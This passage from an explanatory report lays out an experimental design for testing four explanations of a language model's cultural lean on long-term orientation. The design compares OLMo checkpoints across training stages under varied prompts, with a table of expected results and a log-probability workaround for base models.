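The four explanations differ on when the problem should appear and what should fix it. A researcher could test them with a model whose developer publishes versions from each stage of training, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. Each version would answer the same dilemmas and survey questions under four kinds of prompt: one that mentions no country, one that names a country, one that describes in words what people there value, and one that directly instructs the model to follow one pole of the dimension. The researcher would also include some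 date questions that have a right answer.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Too much English text | The long-term lean is present before post-training, and further training on text from a country improves the model's answers for that country |
| Post-training | The lean appears or grows during post-training, and the model becomes worse at following the short-term pole on request |
| Country names say too little | Answers track countries poorly with the name alone but well with the description, at every stage |
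| Poor reasoning about time | Versions that make more mistakes about dates also lean and track worse, and rewriting the dilemmas without dates or delays removes the problem |

More than one of these results could occur, because the lean and the poor tracking may have different causes. The same test on individualism would be a useful comparison. If the model, given only a country's name, tracked country differences well on individualism but not on long-term orientation, it would probably have learned less about how countries differ in thrift and tradition.

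The main practical difficulty is that a model often doesn't follow instructions before post-training, so its answers might appear not to track differences between countries only because it failed to follow the instructions. Researchers could reduce this problem by turning each question into an unfinished sentence, such as one about what most people in Egypt would do with a bonus, and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two possible endings.
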